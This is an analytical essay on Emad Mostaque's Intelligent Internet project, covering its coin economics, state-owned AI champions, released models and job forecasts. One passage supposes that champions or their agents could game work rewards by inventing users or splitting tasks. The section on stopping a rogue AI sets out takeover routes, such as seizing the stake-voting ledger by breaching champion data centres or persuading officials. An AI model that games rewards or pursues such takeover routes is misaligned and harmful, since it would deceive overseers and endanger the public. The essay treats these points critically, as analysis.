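Suppose the champion for Utah runs a cluster of AI chips and gives every resident a daily allowance of free answers. When its turn comes, it puts a receipt for that work into a block, the other champions sign, and it receives 50 coins, less a share for a common treasury. At Bitcoin's pace of one block every ten minutes, each of twelve champions would earn up to 219,000 coins in the first year. Utah's champion has to sell its coins because it pays for chips and electricity in dollars. If its costs are $22 million a year, it needs about $100 a coin. At that price, buyers would have to spend about $260 million a year to absorb all twelve champions' coins.

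The reward does not depend on how much good the work did. A receipt only has to pass a threshold, so a block that records help for a million people earns the same 50 coins as one that records help for a thousand. Mostaque accepted in his interview with Shapira that the benefit would be "just pure computation" at the start. A champion could also invent users. Mostaque allows each person one account but requires no proof of identity for the basic allowance, so a champion could open thousands of accounts, ask itself questions and collect receipts for the answers. His cap on what such accounts can use limits free riders but does little to stop a champion that profits from every request. The work of coordinating agents earns a receipt only if a project has at least three parallel parts, but an agent can easily split one job into three.

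The founders set the first thresholds. Later, a council of fifteen AI agents takes over, and humans sign the final decisions. Other AI agents, called "Sentinels", rerun the tests on disputed receipts and approve new champions. Sentinels are elected by votes that depend on stake, so the organizations that earn the coins have the most say over who inspects them. This is a weak point because the plan began with a complaint about one man's voting shares.

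It is also unclear who would buy the coins. Mostaque gives them three uses: paying fees, serving as champions' stakes and backing local currencies. All three create demand only inside the network, whereas champions need money from outside it. In *Moonshots EP 184* (2025) he proposed that coin sales would fund supercomputers for research on cancer, autism and longevity, which might attract donors. He also told Shapira that he hoped to draw on the money in crypto, most of which he called "crap". People bought Bitcoin with no useful work behind it, so they might buy these coins too, but the useful work would not give the coin a minimum price. Mostaque describes each coin as "collateralized by a verifiable slice of cognition", but an answer already given to a user isn't collateral, because a lender can't seize it.

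By spring 2026 Mostaque was less committed to the currency. He said of the crypto side, "who knows if we'll get there with the time that we have", and put the state champions first.

### State champions in 2026

In the white paper, the champions are mainly operators of the ledger. In *The Founder of Intelligent Internet (ii.inc) has a 50% P(Doom)* (2026), an interview from May, Mostaque described them as companies, "like a utility mixed with a broadcaster". Each would start at a $1 valuation. Local people would invest in the first round and multinationals in the second, and the company would then list on a stock market. His examples were "the AI company of Utah" and "the AI company of Bangladesh".

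Such a company would earn money by reselling access to AI models and helping local organizations use them. Mostaque expects the champions to be among the biggest customers of OpenAI and Anthropic, and hopes this will give them some influence over how the labs behave. Large buyers get better terms, but the champions would still depend on those two companies, with open models as a fallback.

In the same interview he suggested that the champions should be 100% locally owned, which conflicts with a second round for multinationals. But the second round is hard to drop, because a valuation of $1 makes the first shares almost free, so the first round raises almost nothing to pay for chips.

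According to the summary of his July interview in *AI Will END Democracy, And We Aren't Going To Stop it*, the UK champion would start at £1, and Mostaque was exploring whether to give 1% of its equity each year to the children born in the country. Presumably they would share the 1%. About 660,000 children are born in the UK each year, so each would get roughly one 66-millionth of the company, close to an equal share for every resident. If the company were worth £100 billion, a child's share would be worth about £1,500. That would not replace a wage, which matters because Mostaque expects AI to make most people's work worthless.

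In May he promised a series of announcements "in the next few months". It is unclear whether any state champion exists yet.

### What the company has released

Intelligent Internet has published a lot of software. Own Your Mind's *Intelligent Internet*, a review saved in April 2026, credits it with nine models and 20 datasets on Hugging Face. But the reviewer found "no chain, no token" and advised readers to avoid the project for now.

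| Part of the plan | What it would spread | Status |
|---|---|---|
| II-Medical, models for health questions | Computing | Out since 2025; updated that July |
| II-Agent, a general assistant | Computing | Out since May 2025; version 1 by April 2026 |
| Common Ground, for teams of agents | Computing | Out since July 2025 |
| SAGE, policy advice for governments | Computing | Announced October 2025; launch unconfirmed |
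| Foundation Coin | Ownership | No coin or ledger as of April 2026 |
| State champions | Ownership and governance | No confirmed example |

Everything that has clearly shipped lets people run AI for themselves. Mostaque said he left Stability AI to spread ownership and governance of AI, but the parts meant to do that are still only planned.

II-Agent writes software, does research and makes slides. IQ.wiki dates its first release to May 2025, and the code is free to use and alter under the Apache 2.0 licence. Version 1 scored 61.8% on Terminal Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, and 45.1% on SWE Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. Such scores depend heavily on the model inside the agent, and the hosted version came with closed models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A user can run the agent on their own computer and still send every question to a company that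 Mostaque wants people to depend on less.

The medical model is small enough to avoid this. Mostaque told Shapira that it had 7 billion weights, ran on a fifteen-year-old computer, and "outperformed GPT-5 and all human doctors". The model he was promoting in July 2025 had 8 billion weights and scored 48% on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 60% that May, and GPT-5, released in August, beat both models on the test Mostaque had cited.

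Mostaque put doctors' score on HealthBench at 15%. The test marks written replies against lists of points they should contain, so a doctor who answers briefly loses marks. It does not involve examining or treating anyone, and it cannot show that a model outperforms all doctors. The company claimed only that its model was the best open one with under 32 billion weights for medical conversations. A private medical adviser that runs on an old computer is useful even if GPT-5 is better.

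SAGE, the Sovereign AI Governance Engine, is the product closest to Mostaque's hope of giving every policymaker open AI to work with. He and Diamandis announced it in October 2025 at a conference of the Future Investment Initiative, a Saudi-backed institute. Its agents would read each new technical report and work out what it means for a particular country, such as what an advance in robotics means for Rwanda. In spring 2026 Mostaque said that dozens of nations had lined up, that the first few dozen institutions would appear around June, and that everything would be open source by September. It is unclear whether either happened on time. Neither seems to have drawn the attention that a free adviser for every government would probably get, which suggests a delay or a very quiet start.

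In spring 2026 the company also announced Logos, a system for reasoning from first principles, along with two physics papers, and launched Factory, a tool that turns a one-sentence idea into a video. Mostaque had told Shapira that he had decided to leave making media to others.

### Could the network stop a rogue AI?

Mostaque also presents the network as a defence against extinction. He told Shapira that an attacker needs roughly as much computing power as Bitcoin itself to disrupt it. He said that if enough agents were working for people and governments around the world, a hostile AI would "probably have to overcome the compute of that network" to do lasting damage.

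Shapira asked why a superintelligence would bother to outcompute anyone when it could simply know how to take over the world. Bitcoin's computing power protects only the record of who paid whom, and thieves often steal bitcoins by stealing the keys. An AI could design a virus or talk a general into launching a missile without touching Mostaque's ledger.

The comparison does not fit Mostaque's own design either. He replaced Bitcoin's computing race with voting by stake, so an attacker would need to control the champions rather than have more chips than they do. If the twelve champions had equal stakes, someone who broke into five of them could stall the ledger, and someone who controlled eight could approve false blocks. A superintelligence would find it much easier to break into eight data centres than to outbuild a worldwide network.

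Mostaque replied that the question was which would prove more robust, a "human colossus" of people and AIs working together or a single AI that copies itself. Shapira pointed out that Mostaque had already granted that the AI would be vastly more capable than humans. Mostaque then turned to the hope that an AI trained openly on morality and ethics might reach that level first.

His best point was that the agents should differ somewhat in how they represent the world, so that a trick that fooled one might fail on another. That could help against a weaker AI, or against the bad update to a billion robots that he often describes. But the agents would need to be built on many independent models, because agents adapted from a few base models from large companies would tend to share those models' flaws.

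## Forecasts about jobs, AGI and the economy

Mostaque designed the state champions for an economy in which most people can no longer earn a living from mental work. He has described that economy in his August 2025 book, *The Last Economy*, and in many interviews since.

### The argument of *The Last Economy*

In the first chapter, *The Intelligence Inversion*, Mostaque divides history by the main source of wealth, which was land, then labour, then capital. Each time one of these lost its value, people found other work. Farm workers went into factories, and when machines took over factory work, people moved into offices. AI can now do office work, and Mostaque sees no other kind of work for people to move into. He writes that in early 2023 an American writer earned about $35 an hour, while GPT-4 could produce a 750-word draft for about six cents.

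He also writes that for a growing majority of mental tasks, the economic value of a human is negative. He supports this with a list of what workers cost (salary, office space, sick days), which shows only that people are expensive. A worker has negative value if the team would get more done without them. Mostaque argues for this in interviews, where he says people will be the slowest and least capable members of teams made up mostly of AI agents. According to CEOInterviews.AI's profile *Emad Mostaque*, he expects employers to pay workers to leave.

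In spring 2026 he told Shapira that a company would soon be able to push a button and turn an employee's chat logs, drafts and face into a "digital double" that costs "maybe ten bucks a month to run". A heavily used agent costs far more than that now. At the price he quoted for Chinese models, a dollar per million tokens (word fragments), $10 buys ten million tokens, and he said he could use up to a billion a day. He is counting on prices to keep falling by a factor of 10 to 100 every year. At the slower rate, an agent that costs $1,000 a month today would cost $10 a month in two years. But he overstates how far prices have already fallen, giving GPT-3's launch price as $600 per million tokens when OpenAI charged $60.

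Once AI is that cheap, capital can grow without labour. Henry Ford needed workers, and wanted them to earn enough to buy his cars, but a company run by AI can spend its profits on more chips. In a November 2025 interview, The Tea with Myriam François' *The Last Economy*, Mostaque described how this would affect central banks, which cut interest rates in a slump partly so that firms will borrow and hire. If firms borrow to rent AI workers instead, the lost jobs do not come back.

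People then need a source of money other than wages. In the book's introduction, *The Thousand-Day Window*, Mostaque makes universal basic income part of the future he most wants to avoid, "digital feudalism", where a few corporations control the AI and everyone else gets enough to survive but "not enough to matter". Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would also cost $3.2 trillion a year, more than 60% of federal revenue in 2025. He wants people to own the AI instead, through the new currency and the state champions.

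### The jobs he exempts

Mostaque told Shapira that Taylor Swift's job was safe because audiences want a human, and he agreed that the same was true of priests. He gave care homes as another example, but said manual workers would be safe only until robots arrived. He expected his family's village in Bangladesh to be hardly affected because it was largely self-sustaining.

The most surprising exception to Mostaque's forecast of job losses is the public sector. He said a San Francisco transit administrator will probably keep their job "because it's not about performance". François thought governments would be among the first to replace people, and mentioned Albania's AI minister. Mostaque answered that unions would prevent job cuts, and he told Shapira that the public sector would expand. But more than four-fifths of American federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes, mostly on wages.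 If private wages collapse, the government will need something else to tax to hire the people companies let go.

### What economists object

Many economists expect the change to take much longer. Tyler Cowen, in *Human life in a post AGI world*, notes that Americans took 40 years to distribute electricity optimally. He expects strong AI to spread faster than that, but not in a year or two. In *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs*, a September 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, the host asked Mostaque about Cowen's estimate that AI might raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point. Mostaque compared the sceptics to people who ignored COVID until Tom Hanks caught it. He said the hardware for AI was already in place and only the interfaces and workflows were missing.

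Arranging access and accountability can slow adoption, though. A payroll clerk's digital double needs access to the company's bank account, and somebody has to answer for it when it pays the wrong person. Mostaque writes in the book that AI already diagnoses many cancers better than radiologists do, for pennies a scan, yet American hospitals offered a record number of diagnostic radiology training places in 2025. He has partly conceded the point, telling Shapira that innovation still spread slowly and that only 11 million of the world's 8 billion people subscribed to Claude.

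Another objection is that people can still find work when AI is better at everything. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* explains this with a master weaver who is better than the apprentice even at winding bobbins. The apprentice still does the winding because it would take the master away from the loom. Similarly, suppose an AI agent can write 100 reports or answer 20 calls in an hour, while a person can write one report or answer four calls. For each call answered, the agent gives up five reports and the person gives up a quarter of one, so the person should answer the calls.

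This guarantees the person work, but not enough pay to live on. If another agent rents for 10 cents an hour, it answers calls for half a cent each, so nobody will pay the person more than 2 cents an hour. In the discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant concluded that humans would then have a comparative advantage "only in theory", because it would be profitable to turn the resources that keep a person alive into more AI. Mostaque makes a related point in the book, where he contrasts workers who need food and rest with machines that need only electricity. Both arguments assume that AI is plentiful. As long as chips are scarce, another agent is expensive to rent, and people keep the work that would take agents away from more valuable tasks. Mostaque expects the shortage to last only another year or two.

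Economists also expect cheaper production to create new demand. In the book, Mostaque writes that Ford's River Rouge plant went from 100,000 workers in 1930 to 6,000 in 1990 and that the missing 94,000 "found no jobs". But total American employment rose from about 45 million to 119 million over those years. His better reply is that earlier changes left people time to retrain, whereas millions of copies of an AI can improve overnight. When Shapira predicted a boom in huge projects such as transforming the Sahara, Mostaque said he would love that, but AI companies would first go after other software firms' profits because that money comes in faster. He may be right about the next few years, but that does not rule out new work later.

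### What has happened to jobs

Mostaque agreed with François in November 2025 that AI had caused very few job losses so far. She had cited a New York Fed survey in which 40% of service firms used AI but very few had laid anyone off because of it. Mostaque said the damage was showing among graduates, citing Stanford research.

That study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, which cover millions of American workers. It compared jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firms, so that a bad year at one company wouldn't distort the result. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. By July 2025, employment of software developers of that age was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or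 grew. Part of the developers' decline may be due to higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic, but the broader pattern remained when the researchers left out technology firms.

Other studies found smaller effects. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official pay records. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average changes larger than 1%. In March 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic reported no systematic rise since late 2022 in unemployment among Americans in the most exposed jobs, though they saw tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people into those jobs.

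On this evidence, young people are finding it harder to get hired, as Mostaque predicted, while most people who already have jobs are keeping them. The studies mostly cover the years before capable agents spread, so they cannot show what will happen by 2028.

### The forecasts, one by one

| Forecast | Made | Due | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT running offline on phones | June 2023 | End of 2024 | Held |
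| "No programmers in five years" | June 2023 | June 2028 | Not yet due |
| Most outsourced coders in India gone in a year or two | July 2023 | July 2025 | Failed |
| A medical AI "better than any doctor" on any smartphone | September 2025 | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
| A digital replica of you that "will not make mistakes" | November 2025 | November 2026 | Failed |
| "The first job losses will start next year" | November 2025 | End of 2026 | Too vague to score |
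| US unemployment of at least 6.4% | Spring 2026 | April 2028 | Not yet due |
| Young graduates "an additional five percent higher" | Spring 2026 | April 2028 | Not yet due |
| Big training runs "probably have a year left" | Spring 2026 | Spring 2027 | Not yet due |
| No "more compute than we have now" needed for superintelligence | Spring 2026 | No date | Too vague to score |
| Humanoid robots at "a dollar, $2 an hour" | July 2026 | 2029–2030 | Not yet due |

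Mostaque's forecast about ChatGPT on phones came true if "ChatGPT" means a chatbot about as good as the free version from 2023. In April 2024, Microsoft released Phi-3-mini, which scored close to that version on standard tests and ran on an iPhone without an internet connection. The forecast did not come true for OpenAI's own ChatGPT, which still needs a connection.

Mostaque was also right in January 2025, when he posted that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had not faked its low training cost. DeepSeek had reported 2.8 million chip-hours, worth about $5.6 million, for its V3 model. To train a model of that size on that much text in the reported time, each chip would have had to run at about a third of its top speed at standard precision, which is normal for a good lab. The $5.6 million left out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips.

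His forecast about India was badly wrong. The country's technology industry employed about 5.4 million people in early 2023 and 5.8 million two years later. Those totals include people who aren't programmers, but an industry that had lost most of its outsourced programmers would be very unlikely to have grown. Many programmers there could use AI by then, and their employers still kept them on.

That matters for the forecast about programmers everywhere that he made to Diamandis. He brought it forward slightly when he told François there would be no coders "in a couple of years". Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers are still employed, though they increasingly direct and check the work. Most of the roughly 1.7 million software developers whom the US government counted in 2024 are still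 employed too. Mostaque's own engineers told him they would never need more people, which would stop a team from growing but would not eliminate it. There will almost certainly still be programmers in June 2028, though few may write code by hand.

Mostaque's forecast of a digital replica failed by his own account. In November 2025 he said that a replica people could talk to on a video call was six to twelve months away. In autumn 2026, according to the CEOInterviews.AI profile, he said it would take another two years before a company could replace a whole team with doubles that nobody could tell from the originals. The deadline for his medical AI forecast is the end of December. Intelligent Internet's medical model needs about 8 gigabytes of memory, which many cheap phones lack, and no test has shown that it is better than every doctor.

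Mostaque's prediction that job losses would begin in 2026 is hard to check because it includes no number. Employers had already blamed AI for about 55,000 American job cuts in 2025, although some may have been using it as an excuse. His unemployment forecast is much easier to check. The rate was 4.4% in February 2026 and would have to reach 6.4%, which means about 3.4 million more people out of work. Shapira had bet on a similar rise in 2023 and lost $200. The forecast could also come true without AI being the cause, since Mostaque told François that a recession looked likely, and an ordinary recession can add two points. Unemployment among young graduates would be a better sign of AI's effect. If he meant that their rate would be five points above the overall rate, it would reach 11.4%, about twice what it was in 2025.

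The largest companies' spending plans conflict with Mostaque's views on computing power. By Bloomberg's count in October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, most of it connected with AI. Mostaque calls the construction excessive because he expects better methods to let small computers do most office work. The companies could prove him wrong about training runs by continuing them past spring 2027. His claim about how many chips superintelligence needs is harder to disprove, because if someone builds it with more, he can still say that fewer would have been enough. According to the episode notes for *The Founder of Intelligent Internet (ii.inc) has a 50% P(Doom)*, he also suggested in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic "might be in serious economic trouble within two years", a forecast that can't be scored because of the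 word "might".

The robot price is plausible if the machine runs almost constantly. A $20,000 robot that works 20 hours a day for three years costs about 90 cents an hour, before electricity and repairs. At two hours a day in a home, it costs about $9 an hour. In summarized remarks from *AI Will END Democracy, And We Aren't Going To Stop it*, Mostaque puts capable humanoids three to four years away and current output at 20,000 a year. In spring he had imagined factories making 100 million a year within a few years. Reaching that level would take about twelve doublings, so even if output doubled every year, cheap robots would not displace most manual workers until the late 2030s.

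### The thousand days

In the book's introduction, Mostaque estimates that people have roughly a thousand days before the economic change becomes irreversible: "It could be 800. It could be 1,200." A thousand days from August 2025 is May 2028, and his range runs from October 2027 to December 2028.

He told François that the book came out a thousand days after the release of ChatGPT, which is correct to within days. He said the estimate came from extending trends, such as the growth in the length of task an AI can do from ten seconds to seven hours in 2025. That comparison mixes two different measures. Seven hours was roughly how long OpenAI said its coding model could work by itself, while the research group METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. On METR's scale, the best models went from about one hour to nearly five that year. This is fast progress, but it doesn't show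 when office work will end.

At first Mostaque's count fell on schedule, and in November 2025 he said "900 days or so", which again points to May 2028. But in the opening clip of the July 2026 interview, he said people had "a thousand days for your job to be economically irrelevant". By then the original count was below 700, and a new thousand days would end in April 2029. Info-Tech Research Group also uses "within the next 1,000 days" in undated notes for an interview with him, so listeners cannot tell when the period ends.

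His other deadline has also slipped, from spring to autumn 2028. In spring 2026 he said almost all cognitive work would be economically irrelevant in a couple of years, and that autumn he said its value would turn negative in roughly two years. His prediction of what will happen has changed too. In the book, the thousand days are the time left to make meaningful choices about the economy, but he told François they were more about people's economic value. Only the later version can be tested, because nobody can observe the moment when a change becomes irreversible.

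### Has AGI arrived?

According to the summary of the July 2026 interview, Mostaque predicted AGI in three to four years, with superintelligence possibly following within a day. Audible's notes to the same interview, *AI Will RUN Our Countries Soon! We Aren't Ready!*, also quote him as saying that AGI is only a few years away. But when he debated Yampolskiy later that year, he said that AI had already passed AGI.

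In Into the Impossible, he defined AGI by whether you could "tell the AI from a human worker on the other side of a screen", and he also called it "actually competent intelligence". The July summary doesn't define AGI, but it gives the same three to four years for AGI and for capable humanoid robots, so he may have had in mind an AI that can also do physical work. In November 2025 he had described the labs' goal as AI that "can do everything a human can do and more". By that broader definition, AGI could be years away even if AI already passes for an office worker.

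That would reconcile the two dates, but it doesn't fit what he told Shapira in spring, when he said existing models had "competent intelligence as a precursor to actual general intelligence". A few months later he was calling competent intelligence AGI. Even the narrow definition conflicts with his forecasts about jobs, because in autumn 2026 he still thought it would take two years to make digital doubles that colleagues couldn't tell from the real person.
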